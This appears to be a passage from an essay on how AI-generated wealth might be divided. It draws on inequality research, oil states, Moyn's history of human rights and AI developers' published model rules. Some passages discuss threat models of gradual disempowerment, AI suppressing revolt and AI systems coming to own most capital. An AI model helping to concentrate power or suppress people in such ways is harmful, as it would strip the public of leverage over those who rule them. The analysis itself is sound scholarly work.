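These studies also provide little evidence about someone like the controller, since a person at the 90th percentile is a successful professional, not a billionaire. Page, Bartels and Seawright came closer in *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013), interviewing 83 very wealthy people around Chicago. Only 43 percent agreed that the government must see that no one is without food, clothing or shelter, compared with 68 percent of the public. The sample was small and local, but the result suggests that the influence of the very wealthy could threaten the minimum as well as the division of the surplus.

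### When rulers no longer need workers

In all these studies, the rich still needed other people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that this need explains much of what states and companies do for ordinary people. States build schools, roads and fair courts partly because productive citizens bring in more tax. Companies offer high salaries and free meals to avoid losing staff to competitors. If AI did the work more cheaply, these investments would bring no return. Drago and Laine add that a state which taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind rivals that did not.

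*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that does not require anyone to plan a seizure of power. It distinguishes explicit ways of steering a society, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because institutions cannot run without them. A government that relies on human soldiers cannot mistreat the population they come from too badly, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. AI could replace taxpayers, soldiers and officials at around the same time. Elections might continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring the results.

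Redistribution does not fully solve this problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state taxes AI and supports everyone, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If a legislature took over the payments in the 100-person community, the 99 would no longer depend on the controller's goodwill. They would depend on the legislature's goodwill instead, unless they could still remove the legislature.

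*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs support, because a society with a failing economy and government might not be able to keep building data centres and robots.

The argument also applies more strongly to the surplus than to the minimum. At an output of 10,000 units, giving 5 units to each of the 99 takes less than 5 percent of output, so even a mildly benevolent ruler might keep doing it. People who wanted 50 units each would need some leverage over the ruler.

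### Pensioners, disabled people and the welfare state

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that could do nearly all human work.) Almost every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. Trammell and Ho argue that such transfers could last without workers, because each rich person would keep paying taxes to avoid punishment by a legal system that other rich people's taxes fund.

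The welfare state shows that individuals can receive support without being productive, but not that a whole population can. Pensioners are a weaker example than they seem, because most of them used to work, they vote in large numbers, and people who work now support pensions partly because they expect to need one. People who have been unable to work all their lives are a better test. Rich countries do support them, though often less generously, but they too have relatives and fellow citizens whose labour the state needs.

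Trammell and Ho themselves see why people might want a stronger guarantee. They describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which robot owners cooperate with one another only if each makes a yearly payment to everyone else. A change in the relations among the owners could end it, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Distribution A is even more fragile because it has only one owner, so nobody can punish a missed payment.

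They compare ways of giving citizens more control, from cash payments to ownership of capital. Their most extreme example is a device that lets each citizen shut down some valuable equipment, much as workers can now withdraw their labour by striking. They acknowledge that letting people destroy critical infrastructure would carry immense risks.

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, suggest that people could keep political power without being needed for production, because the ability to cause destruction may remain widespread. They compare this to people going to the gym once work no longer kept them fit. In a comment on their essay, Kulveit replied that biological weapons, one of their examples, threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, rulers would have a reason to confine the population. This seems a strong objection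 to relying on violence, though it doesn't apply to a legal right to switch off equipment that those in control need.

### Whether fortunes keep their order after automation

A controller's power would worry people less if someone else could overtake the controller. Rudolf Laine argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that this might become impossible. Today a rich investor still has to find talented people, who are rare, hard to recognize and sometimes unwilling to sell their services, so a gifted person without money has a way up. An investor who could copy an AI researcher, or start hundreds of AI-run companies, would not need to share the proceeds with a founder. Laine later stressed that he was more concerned about society having less reason to care about people, and about existing powers becoming entrenched, than about unequal wealth.

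Scott Alexander set out the financial argument in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If nobody can earn money by working, and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate and the rich stay ahead by the same proportion forever. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, because they doubt that the rich and the poor will save equally or earn equal returns.

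The table shows how much the results depend on these assumptions. The controller starts with 100 units of capital and each of the 99 starts with 1. Unless otherwise noted, capital earns 20 percent a year, nobody has wages, and everyone reinvests half of what their capital earns. The tax takes 2 percent of each person's wealth every year and pays the proceeds out equally, and everyone invests what they receive.

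| Assumption | Controller's wealth after 30 years, as a multiple of another person's |
|---|---|
| Same returns and saving | 100 |
| Controller earns 24 percent | 172 |
| Controller reinvests 90 percent of earnings | 822 |
| Controller reinvests 90 percent, with the tax | 184 |
| Same returns and saving, with the tax | 38 |
| Controller reinvests 90 percent, the others nothing | About 14,300 |

The last row is the closest to distribution A. If 5 units barely cover what people need, the 99 cannot save anything, so they fall further behind even when everyone earns the same return. In Alexander's example of a more generous minimum, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income and earned a thousandfold return would have $25 million a year later. So a minimum that leaves room for saving improves people's future position more than one that barely covers their needs.

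Trammell and Patel give two reasons to expect unequal returns. Large investors can afford better advice, and they can buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. The richest 1 percent of American households already hold 54 percent of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half hold 1 percent. Even if returns, saving and taxes were equal, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

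Their argument depends on machines becoming full substitutes for workers. When production needs both machines and workers, an extra hammer is worth less if there are no more hands to use it, so investment by the rich lowers the return on capital and raises wages. If robots can use the hammers, this correction to inequality disappears. *Uneven Growth* models an earlier stage, in which automation increases inequality by raising the returns to wealth while wages at the bottom stagnate.

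In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) questions whether labour's share of income will fall to zero and whether a global tax on capital would then be essentially the only remedy. He wants to separate several issues that the essay he criticises combines, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that key assumptions in such debates often go unstated and are sometimes absurd. Kulveit, in a comment, doubts that today's rich would keep their position, since AI systems with better information might end up owning most of the capital.

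Alexander also considers whether inheritance could change the order. If a fortune is divided among four children, and then among four children each, every grandchild gets a sixteenth. But some rich families would keep their fortunes together, so he doubts this would matter much. He thinks it more likely that governments would intervene, because voters who oppose wealth taxes now may feel differently about immortal, unemployed plutocrats. Laine is less hopeful, citing the historical argument that large reductions in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice.

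Trammell and Patel agree with Alexander that redistribution should become easier in one respect, because a government would no longer need to reward hard work. But taxing capital discourages saving, which would slow growth more in an economy driven by capital than it does today. Owners could also move their capital. An investor who sends all new investment to whichever of two jurisdictions has the lower tax would take roughly a decade to have twice as much there at a return of 5 percent, and no more than a year at 100 percent. The 2 percent tax in the table therefore works only if the controller cannot take the AI elsewhere.

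### Oil states and claims that courts enforce

Oil states are the closest thing to a test, because their rulers can get rich without taxing anyone's work. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both had been very poor, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty.

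Some rulers who do not need workers are evidently generous, and others are not. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers share their wealth when they fear being overthrown, as Oman's did during a rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s. This supports part of the pessimists' case. The Omani public had leverage even though its rulers did not need its labor, but an AI that could predict and suppress revolt would remove that leverage too.

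Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but receive few of the benefits that citizens get. Their work gains them little because employers can replace them and the state can deport them, while citizens do well because rulers want their loyalty. How much influence the 99 would lose through automation therefore depends on how much of it now comes from work and how much from citizenship.

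Norway is the hopeful example. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, and Drago and Laine credit the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before the oil. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti's finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already highly democratic did not. However, oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still needs its workers and hasn't faced the situation that full automation would create.

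The legal form of a payment matters too, but recipients' votes can protect it better than a statutory formula does. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, yet Congress has seldom cut the pensions of people already receiving them, because of pensioners' votes. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund under a statutory formula. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the dividend depended on the legislature's annual budget.

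Unlike an income paid by the government, shares in an AI company would not need renewing in each budget, but their holders would still depend on courts and police to protect them. Researchers could compare how often governments have broken promises to pay people an income with how often they have seized or diluted small holdings, especially where those governments did not rely on the holders' taxes or labour. They should also record whether holders who sued got their money back. This record would not show how holders would fare if AI could replace judges and police, because every oil state so far has needed people to hear such cases and enforce the rulings.

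## Human rights and rising material inequality since the 1970s

Since the 1970s, human rights guarantees have spread across the world, while in many countries the gap between the rich and everyone else has grown much wider. In *Not Enough*, the historian Samuel Moyn (2018) argues that the two could happen together because human rights set a minimum for everyone but no upper limit on what anyone may have.

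Moyn asks readers to imagine that a man called Croesus owns everything in the world. Croesus hates torture and hunger, and gives everyone food, water, health care and even holidays. Moyn thinks human rights could be perfectly realized in this world. A's rule comes close to it at an output of 10,000 units, when the controller has 95 percent of everything. The example goes slightly too far, because the Universal Declaration also requires equal suffrage, and voters could decide to tax Croesus, though nothing in the Declaration obliges them to.

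### Two aims that once went together

Moyn traces the pursuit of both sufficiency and equality to the Jacobins, the radicals who governed France in 1793 and 1794. According to Tocqueville21's *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Cash Value of Status*, they reformed inheritance, divided feudal estates and imposed progressive taxes. Thomas Paine, by contrast, wanted a minimum but wrote that he did not care "how affluent some may be" so long as nobody was miserable as a result.

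The welfare states of the mid-twentieth century again pursued both aims, providing pensions and health care while high taxes and strong unions held down top incomes. Moyn reads the Universal Declaration of 1948 as a template for such states. The Declaration lists only minimums, but many of the governments that adopted it were also trying to narrow the gap between classes. Moyn does not want to restore these states as they were, because they treated women as dependants, discriminated by race and often ruled colonies.

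According to a review on the history website Bunk, some of their builders had a less flattering motive. They hoped to avoid choosing between sufficiency and equality by raising the minimum so high that the remaining gaps would stop mattering politically. If so, part of the equality of that period was a by-product of a generous minimum rather than an aim in its own right.

Moyn also thinks governments accepted redistribution partly because they feared organized workers and communism more than high taxes. This fits Eibl and Hertog's finding that oil-rich rulers share their wealth when they fear being overthrown.

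### The attempt to make countries equal

As colonies became independent, some of their leaders wanted to extend the welfare state's aims to the whole world. In 1974 the United Nations General Assembly adopted their programme for closing the gap between rich and poor countries, the New International Economic Order. It called for more aid, cheaper credit, debt forgiveness and transfers of technology.

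The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch had supplied much of the reasoning. He argued that countries that exported raw materials and imported manufactured goods would keep falling behind, and that they should join forces to raise their prices. Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, compared this to a trade union. The threat to raise prices together seemed credible because oil exporters had just quadrupled the price of crude.

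The programme nearly reversed the priorities of human rights. It sought equality between states and left each state to decide how to treat its own people. Nyerere even asked poor countries not to criticize one another's tyrannies while negotiating with rich ones. In the example of Alta and Brava, the programme would have supported Brava's claim to a narrower gap, which Rawls rejected, but Brava's rulers could have kept whatever Alta paid.

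Moyn blames its failure on a short-sighted commodities strategy, an unlikely coalition and the resistance of rich countries. The campaign was nearly over by the time Beitz proposed a global difference principle in 1979, and the debt crisis of the early 1980s ended it. The imbalance the campaign was meant to correct has persisted. *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1 percent of world output flows from poorer to richer countries each year through the financial system, roughly three times what comes back as development aid.

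### A minimum without an upper limit

Human rights groups became prominent in the 1970s by campaigning against torture and political imprisonment, chiefly in Latin America and Eastern Europe. Development economists, meanwhile, turned from national growth to people's basic needs. When human rights groups took up social and economic rights after the Cold War, they too focused on minimums. Moyn argues that sufficiency outlasted equality as a worldwide ideal.

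Not every campaigner wanted this. Police had beaten Zdena Tominová for speaking for Charter 77, a group of Czechoslovak dissidents. In a 1981 lecture in Dublin, she said she was still grateful for the levelling of classes she had known as a child, and still hoped for a socialist society in which nobody had priority because their family was rich.

Moyn supports his account with a graph of how often "socialism" and "human rights" appear in English-language books. "Human rights" overtook "socialism" around 1989. The legal scholar Katharine Young, reviewing the book for Inference, says the graph shows that the language of human rights replaced the language of equality. The graph doesn't show that much, because "socialism" was also the name of a system of government, and writers had less reason to mention it once most socialist governments had fallen. They could still have cared about equality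 and called it something else. Even if interest in equality did decline, the graph would not show whether human rights caused the decline.

### What happened to poverty and inequality

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. The first row of the table uses the Bank's 2025 estimates. The other rows use the 2018, 2022 and 2026 editions of the *World Inequality Report*, with the share of the richest 0.001 percent as reported by The Wire.

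| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty | About 2.3 billion (1990) | About 800 million (2025) |
| Within countries: average income of the richest tenth of people, as a multiple of the poorest half's | 8.5 (1980) | 15 (2020) |
| Between countries: average income of the richest tenth of countries, as a multiple of the poorest half's | About 50 (2000) | Just under 40 (2020) |
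| Richest 1 percent's share of income, United States | About 10% (1980) | About 20% (2016) |
| Richest 1 percent's share of income, Western Europe | About 10% (1980) | About 12% (2016) |
| Richest 0.001 percent's share of the world's wealth | About 4% (1995) | About 6% (2025) |

Whether the world became more unequal depends on the measure. In a review of Moyn's book, the law professor Eric Posner pointed out that inequality had risen within countries but fallen between them and across the world's population as a whole. Growth in China accounts for much of that fall. The reforms behind that growth also increased inequality within China, where the rise was among the steepest in the world.

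Global inequality remains extreme. The richest tenth of people receive 53 percent of the world's income and the poorest half receive 8 percent, according to Storyboard18's *World's richest 10% take over half of global income* (2026). Wealth is even more concentrated, with the richest tenth owning about three-quarters and the poorest half 2 percent, according to Gómez-Carrera and colleagues. By their figures, the average member of the richest 0.001 percent, a group of fewer than 60,000 people, owns about 150,000 times as much as the average person in the poorest half.

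The fall in extreme poverty is an enormous gain, but $3 a day is well below what most sufficientarians would call enough. Legal guarantees did not cause most of the fall. Moyn credits China's market reforms with lifting more people out of extreme poverty than any government or movement had before, and China's leaders were not carrying out a human rights programme.

### Causing inequality, excusing it and failing to stop it

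The boldest claim about this history is that human rights politics helped cause rising inequality. The journalist Naomi Klein came close to this claim in writing about Chile, where General Pinochet's dictatorship imposed free-market policies after 1973. She argued that groups such as Amnesty International reported the dictatorship's torture without asking what economic programme it served, and so helped the economists behind that programme escape blame.

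Moyn calls this exaggerated and implausible. Chile was unusual, since Brazil and Argentina turned strongly towards free markets only after their dictatorships ended. He also describes human rights as "ineffectual in practice" against market reform. A movement too weak to slow the reforms is unlikely to have been a major cause of them.

Jessica Whyte offers better evidence for a causal role in *Powerless companions or fellow travellers?* (2018). She examines Liberté sans Frontières, a foundation that the French leaders of Médecins Sans Frontières set up in 1985. It used the language of human rights to attack the economic demands of former colonies, so here human rights advocates actively opposed redistribution. But because the foundation appeared years after the New International Economic Order had failed, it could not have caused that defeat, though it could have helped to discredit a revival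 of the programme.

A more moderate claim is that human rights made inequality easier to accept. An essay for the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, discusses critics who see human rights' close compatibility with free-market policies as a form of complicity. Moyn is inconsistent on this point. In *Human Rights Are Not Enough* (2018), an essay adapted from the book, he writes that human rights are "not to blame for inequality" but also that they "helped prettify neoliberalism", his term for the politics of freer markets and smaller welfare states. If this made people resist neoliberalism less, human rights are partly to blame for inequality. To show that it did, he would need evidence that the public would have tolerated less inequality if human rights had been less prominent.

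Young reads the book as also suggesting that human rights crowded out more effective opponents of the free market. This could have happened if activists and donors moved from unions and socialist parties to human rights groups. But they may have already lost faith in socialism, in which case they would have left anyway. Posner treats the collapse of socialism as a possible cause of both trends. Asked by EachOther about how egalitarianism disappeared, Moyn said, "I don't really have an account of that", and without such an account he cannot show that human rights displaced it.

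Moyn most consistently argues that human rights did nothing to stop inequality from rising, because they contain no norm against it. This claim is much easier to establish, but it is a weak basis for blame. Gráinne de Búrca (2018), in *Shaming Human Rights*, points out that democracy also failed to stop inequality over the same decades, and asks whether Moyn has lost faith in democracy too.

Rahina Zarma (2019), in *Book Review*, thinks Moyn is too easy on the powerful. The World Bank promoted basic needs while rich countries were resisting the demand for equality, which suggests to Zarma that the emphasis on sufficiency was more deliberate than Moyn allows. The minimum would then have been a concession meant to head off a larger demand. The timing is consistent with this reading, but proving it would require records of what officials at the Bank and in rich countries were trying to achieve.

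### What the movement's defenders say

Moyn separates equal status, such as equal treatment of women and racial minorities, from equality of income and wealth, and thinks human rights advanced only equal status. De Búrca replies that the two are closely linked. She cites United Nations figures showing that a fifth of the world's poorest people have disabilities, and that 98 percent of disabled children in developing countries do not go to school. Ending discrimination against disabled people would raise the incomes of some of the poorest people. But the overall distribution could remain just as unequal, even if every group had its proportionate share of billionaires and of people on the minimum.

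Young gives examples of campaigns that did confront owners. Activists invoked the right to health to challenge patents that kept HIV drugs unaffordable, and in some cases they brought prices down. Protests against water privatization, including in Bolivia, led up to the United Nations' recognition of a right to water in 2010. These campaigns show that meeting a minimum can take income or control from the people at the top, though everyone's medicine and water might cost a controller with 9,505 units only a small share of them.

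Young also notes that people within the movement have long criticized the idea of a minimum core for requiring too little of richer countries. Paul O'Connell makes a similar point in LPE Project's *Capitalism, Inequality, and Human Rights*, objecting that Moyn treats a varied movement as a monolith. The large American organizations Moyn concentrates on were slow to take up social rights, but groups elsewhere took them up sooner.

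*Human Rights Under Attack* (2018), a review essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, says Moyn "cavalierly dismisses" what the human rights movement achieved and the people who risked their lives for it. Moyn does credit human rights campaigns with restraining repression and violence, and he wants other movements to supplement them. The essay also says he believes human rights ended up abetting neoliberalism, a claim he explicitly denies. The movement's achievements are a reason not to conclude from his history that a minimum isn't worth having, since protection from torture or hunger is no less valuable when a billionaire has it too.

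### Reading a limit on inequality into the law

Several people have tried to make inequality itself a human rights matter. In 1986 the UN General Assembly declared a right to development, which Moyn describes as an attempt to salvage part of the New International Economic Order by treating an unjust world economy as a violation of rights. The declaration had little effect. Critics thought it vague, and many activists suspected that governments wanted to use it to deflect criticism of how they treated their own people.

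In 2015 Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, addressed inequality within countries. In a passage that Moyn quotes in openDemocracy's *Human rights and the age of inequality*, Alston acknowledged that international human rights law contained "no explicitly stated right to equality". But he argued that if extreme inequality causes extreme poverty or violates other rights, states must reduce it to protect those rights.

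Like the need-based case for limitarianism, this argument would lose its main support if an AI secured everyone's minimum. Alston would then have to rely on other harms, such as the rich buying political influence. Appeals to taxation would lose their main support too. In 2025 the Covenant's monitoring committee called for progressive taxes in a statement on tax policy, which help states pay for the rights they have promised. A state that could pay for all those rights with a twentieth of output would have little need for the extra revenue.

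Another approach extends the ban on discrimination. Young reports that recent human rights standards forbid discrimination based on socioeconomic status, as well as race and sex. Under such a rule, a hospital could not turn patients away for being poor. But the rule concerns how people treat those who have less, and does not forbid distribution A.

Joel Pruce is more optimistic. In *Floors, Ceilings, and Beams*, he argues that human rights can support defences against extreme wealth as well as poverty. The law at least leaves room for this, since the 1966 Covenant was, as Moyn notes, the first declaration of rights in history to omit a protection for property. A controller challenging a tax would therefore have to look outside the Covenant for a right to keep the surplus.

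### How to test whether a minimum encourages concentration

This history shows that a widely shared minimum norm can coexist with growing concentration at the top. Supporters of other minimal norms, including norms for AI, should therefore not expect a minimum to restrain concentration on its own. But the human rights minimum has never been fully met, and some 800 million people remain in extreme poverty. The record therefore provides no evidence of how people would treat the surplus once everyone was secure. They might lose interest in it, or have more time and confidence to demand a share.

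Simple comparisons between countries give little support to the idea that adopting human rights raises inequality. India joined the Covenant in 1979, but its inequality rose mainly after the market reforms of 1991. In China, much of the increase came before it joined in 2001. Inequality rose much more in the United States, which has never ratified the Covenant, than in the countries of Western Europe, which have. Market reforms and tax policy fit these differences better than treaty membership does.

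Statistical studies have mostly tested whether social rights work. In *Do Social Rights Affect Social Outcomes?* (2019), Christian Bjørnskov and Jacob Mchangama studied 160 countries from 1960 to 2010 and found no robust evidence of benefits from adding rights to education, health and social security to a constitution. In *Rights without Resources* (2017), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg found no meaningful increase in government spending on education or health after countries adopted such rights. These results support Moyn's view that the rights were weak, and make it less plausible that the rights greatly affected inequality in either direction. But neither study was designed to explain the share of income going to the top.

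A better test would compare countries that made similar market reforms but made social rights enforceable at different times. Court rulings that made existing rights enforceable would be especially useful, because governments did not choose their timing. Researchers could check whether top income shares rose faster after such rulings than in countries still without one. They should also track union membership, donations to campaign groups and how often party manifestos mentioned redistribution. If human rights crowded out egalitarian politics, support for egalitarian politics should fall after the rulings. If that support was already falling at the same rate before them, the collapse of socialism would be a more likely explanation.

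An experiment could test the effect on public opinion more directly. Researchers would tell one group that an AI company had guaranteed everyone a minimum income, and a second group that it had made no promise. A third group would read about the guarantee plus a sentence saying that it did not settle who should get the company's remaining gains. All three groups would then say how heavily they would tax those gains. If the guarantee alone reduced support for the tax but the added sentence restored it, people proposing a minimal norm could avoid much of the harm by stating plainly that the division of the surplus was still open.

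## What AI developers' documents and benefit-sharing proposals promise

AI developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Like human rights treaties, these documents mostly rule out the worst conduct, and they leave much of the rest to whoever instructs the model. Developers, legislators and researchers have also proposed ways of sharing AI's gains. Some would guarantee only a minimum, while others would give people a claim that grows with output.

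### Anthropic's constitution and lawful wealth

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and act. It mostly favors good judgment over strict rules. It lists, in no particular order, values for Claude to weigh when a request might do harm, including "equal and fair treatment of all individuals", protection of vulnerable groups, people's autonomy, the rule of law and "societal benefits from innovation and progress".

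These values do not determine how gains should be distributed. Equal treatment could mean equal shares, which would favour B, or only the absence of discrimination, which A satisfies because it gives each of the 99 the same amount. Autonomy and the rule of law might support letting an owner choose A, while concern for vulnerable groups supports a minimum.

Askell and colleagues are much more specific about power. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they worry that rulers with AI would no longer need people's cooperation. They therefore say Claude should think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs used to require, and refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. They say Claude should judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and acts openly.

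Flagrant cases also fall under the hard constraints, which no instruction can override. One forbids helping any group that tries to seize "unprecedented and illegitimate degrees of absolute societal, military, or economic control". Lawful wealth doesn't easily fit this description. Askell and colleagues list building better products as a fair way to gain power and accept that normal economic life involves seeking advantage. A controller would probably pass all these tests, whether they kept 505 units or 9,505, if they built the AI, published the accounts and remained subject to a legislature that could raise taxes.

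Other passages could count against the controller, but only as considerations to weigh. Askell and colleagues note that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power. They want Claude to consider whether a use of power is broadly beneficial and whether most of the people affected would endorse it. In A, 99 of the 100 people would probably prefer B. They also count an AI that serves "some narrow class of people rather than humanity as a whole" among the biggest risks of catastrophe. A controller with 95 percent of output might be such a class, but that passage is about takeovers and other disasters, and an unequal division of income might be neither.

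The constitution therefore restricts wealth mainly where it brings unaccountable power. This resembles the political argument for limitarianism, but the constitution sets no upper limit on wealth. The hard constraints also apply only to Claude's own actions. They forbid Claude from helping a controller seize a country, but do not direct it to stop a controller who is using a different AI.

Anthropic expects to keep revising *Claude's Constitution*. In late November 2026, the constitution's web page had nearly the same preface as the January document, including a statement that some specialized models do not fully fit the constitution. An AI that ran an economy might well be a specialized model.

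### What OpenAI and Google commit to

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to using its influence over advanced AI for the benefit of all and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company rejects AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, add that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

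The company states these as aims, and it emphasizes wide access and competition as remedies. Both can spread useful tools without spreading income. As with the right to share in science, whoever controls the AI could give everyone free access to it and still keep most of the income it earns.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains its instructions to models. Its chain of command starts with root-level rules, which mostly prohibit conduct such as contributing to catastrophes, causing physical harm or breaking the law. Instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by those from developers who build products on its models, and then those from users. Apart from the root-level rules, the Spec "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to these parties. OpenAI also lists red lines, which rule out helping with mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes, among other things. None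 concerns how people divide income or wealth.

Where OpenAI's fixed rules don't cover a choice, the person instructing the model usually makes it. The human rights treaties, by contrast, don't address the surplus, leaving it to some further principle or to a democratic public. OpenAI does not claim that whatever the person chooses is just, but the model behaves much as it would under the permissive reading of a minimum.

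OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026 and announced the new text in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new text is organized around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the others as minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

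Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command essentially the same. One change that could matter to the 99 is that OpenAI moved a rule about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. If the AI's land purchases were raising everyone else's rent, the controller could tell it to disregard this, though that may also have been possible under the old version.

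Google's nearest equivalent is its AI Principles, revised in 2025, which guide the company more than they instruct a model. They commit Google to developing AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. A test of overall benefit gives no reason to prefer any of A, B and C over the others if a unit does the same good whoever receives it.

### A model told to carry out distribution A

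Suppose the controller lawfully owns the AI and everything it produces, and tells it to pay each of the 99 exactly 5 units and transfer the rest to the controller. Claude and OpenAI's GPT would probably both comply.

Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. A minimum works like a safety code because it protects the 99 and leaves everything else to the client. Claude could express concern or decline, but Askell and colleagues want it to tend strongly towards conventional, expected behaviour. They also want it to avoid volunteering political opinions, which include opinions on how much the rich should keep.

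OpenAI takes a similar position in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". GPT may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision. GPT could therefore tell the controller that the others might resent A, and then carry out A.

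The table shows the likely results for several versions of the instruction. These results are inferences from the two companies' documents, since neither company has promised a particular response to these cases.

| Instruction | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Pay each of the 99 exactly 5 units, under a legislature that can change this | Probably complies, perhaps after raising concerns | Probably complies, perhaps after pointing out consequences |
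| Divide the output, with no rule given | Uses its own judgment or asks | Infers what the controller wants or asks |
| Pay 5 units and hide output from the tax office | Refuses | Refuses, because this is illegal |
| Pay 5 units and stop elections that could lead to a tax | Refuses | Refuses, because this erodes civic participation |

The second row matters because Askell and colleagues generally hold Claude to a higher standard when it acts without explicit instructions. They say a financial adviser is likewise more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for doing so on the client's orders. A model told only to "divide the output" would therefore be more responsible for choosing A than one told to carry out A. A developer could tell its models to favour those with less in such cases without overriding anyone's instructions.

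Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. Researchers could give current models all four instructions, then repeat them with an output of 10,000 units.

### Fixed payments and growing shares

Even if every model followed its instructions perfectly, the 99 would need another source of income above the minimum. A universal basic income, which is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, would produce distribution A if a law fixed it at 5 units, but it would grow with the economy if the law set it at a percentage of output.

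Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has predicted since 2023 that AI will bring a "universal high income" instead of a basic one, but he has not set out a rule that would produce it. Trammell and Ho note that a basic income set at a fixed percentage of output might deserve the name "universal high income" if output exploded. The difference between a basic and a high income could therefore depend on whether payments are indexed to output.

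In a 2024 interview, Altman suggested "universal basic compute", in which each person would get a share of the computing power that runs a future AI model and could use, sell or donate it. Each share would grow as the total grew, but its value would also depend on the price of computing. No programme exists to carry out the proposal.

Altman's earlier essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) contains a more developed plan. Large American companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. A fund would distribute both to all adult citizens. If citizens kept every share, they would own half of these companies after about 28 years. But they could sell their shares, so ownership could become concentrated again.

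Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would create a public fund with half the stock of the largest AI companies. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also proposes a public wealth fund, to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The size of such a stake matters as much as its form. A fund that owned 1 percent of the controller's AI and divided the profits equally would give each person a tenth of a unit when output was 1,000.

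Other plans rely on promises by companies and their owners. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits. Under its illustrative schedule, a company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $1 trillion would owe $9 billion. No leading developer appears to have adopted the clause.

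Committing early costs a company little while such profits are unlikely, but a company that eventually earned a tenth of world output might be powerful enough to break its promise.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports progressive taxation in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and reports that the company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The sum could be very large, but the founders would choose who received it. OpenAI's non-profit foundation held about 26 percent of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. This stake grows with the company's value, but members of the public have no individual right to any of the money.

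The next table applies several of these plans to the 100-person community. In this example, the AI produces all the output, the controller would keep everything without a plan, and all 100 people, including the controller, share each payment equally. In the windfall row, the community represents the whole world.

| Plan | Each of the 99, output 1,000 | Each of the 99, output 10,000 | What secures the payment |
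|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed basic income of 5 | 5 | 5 | A law |
| Basic income of 11% of output | 1.1 | 11 | A law |
| Windfall Clause schedule | 4.7 | 47 | The controller's earlier promise |
| Public fund that owns half | 5 | 50 | Shares held by the state |
| Citizens own half directly | 5 | 50 | Shares held by each person |

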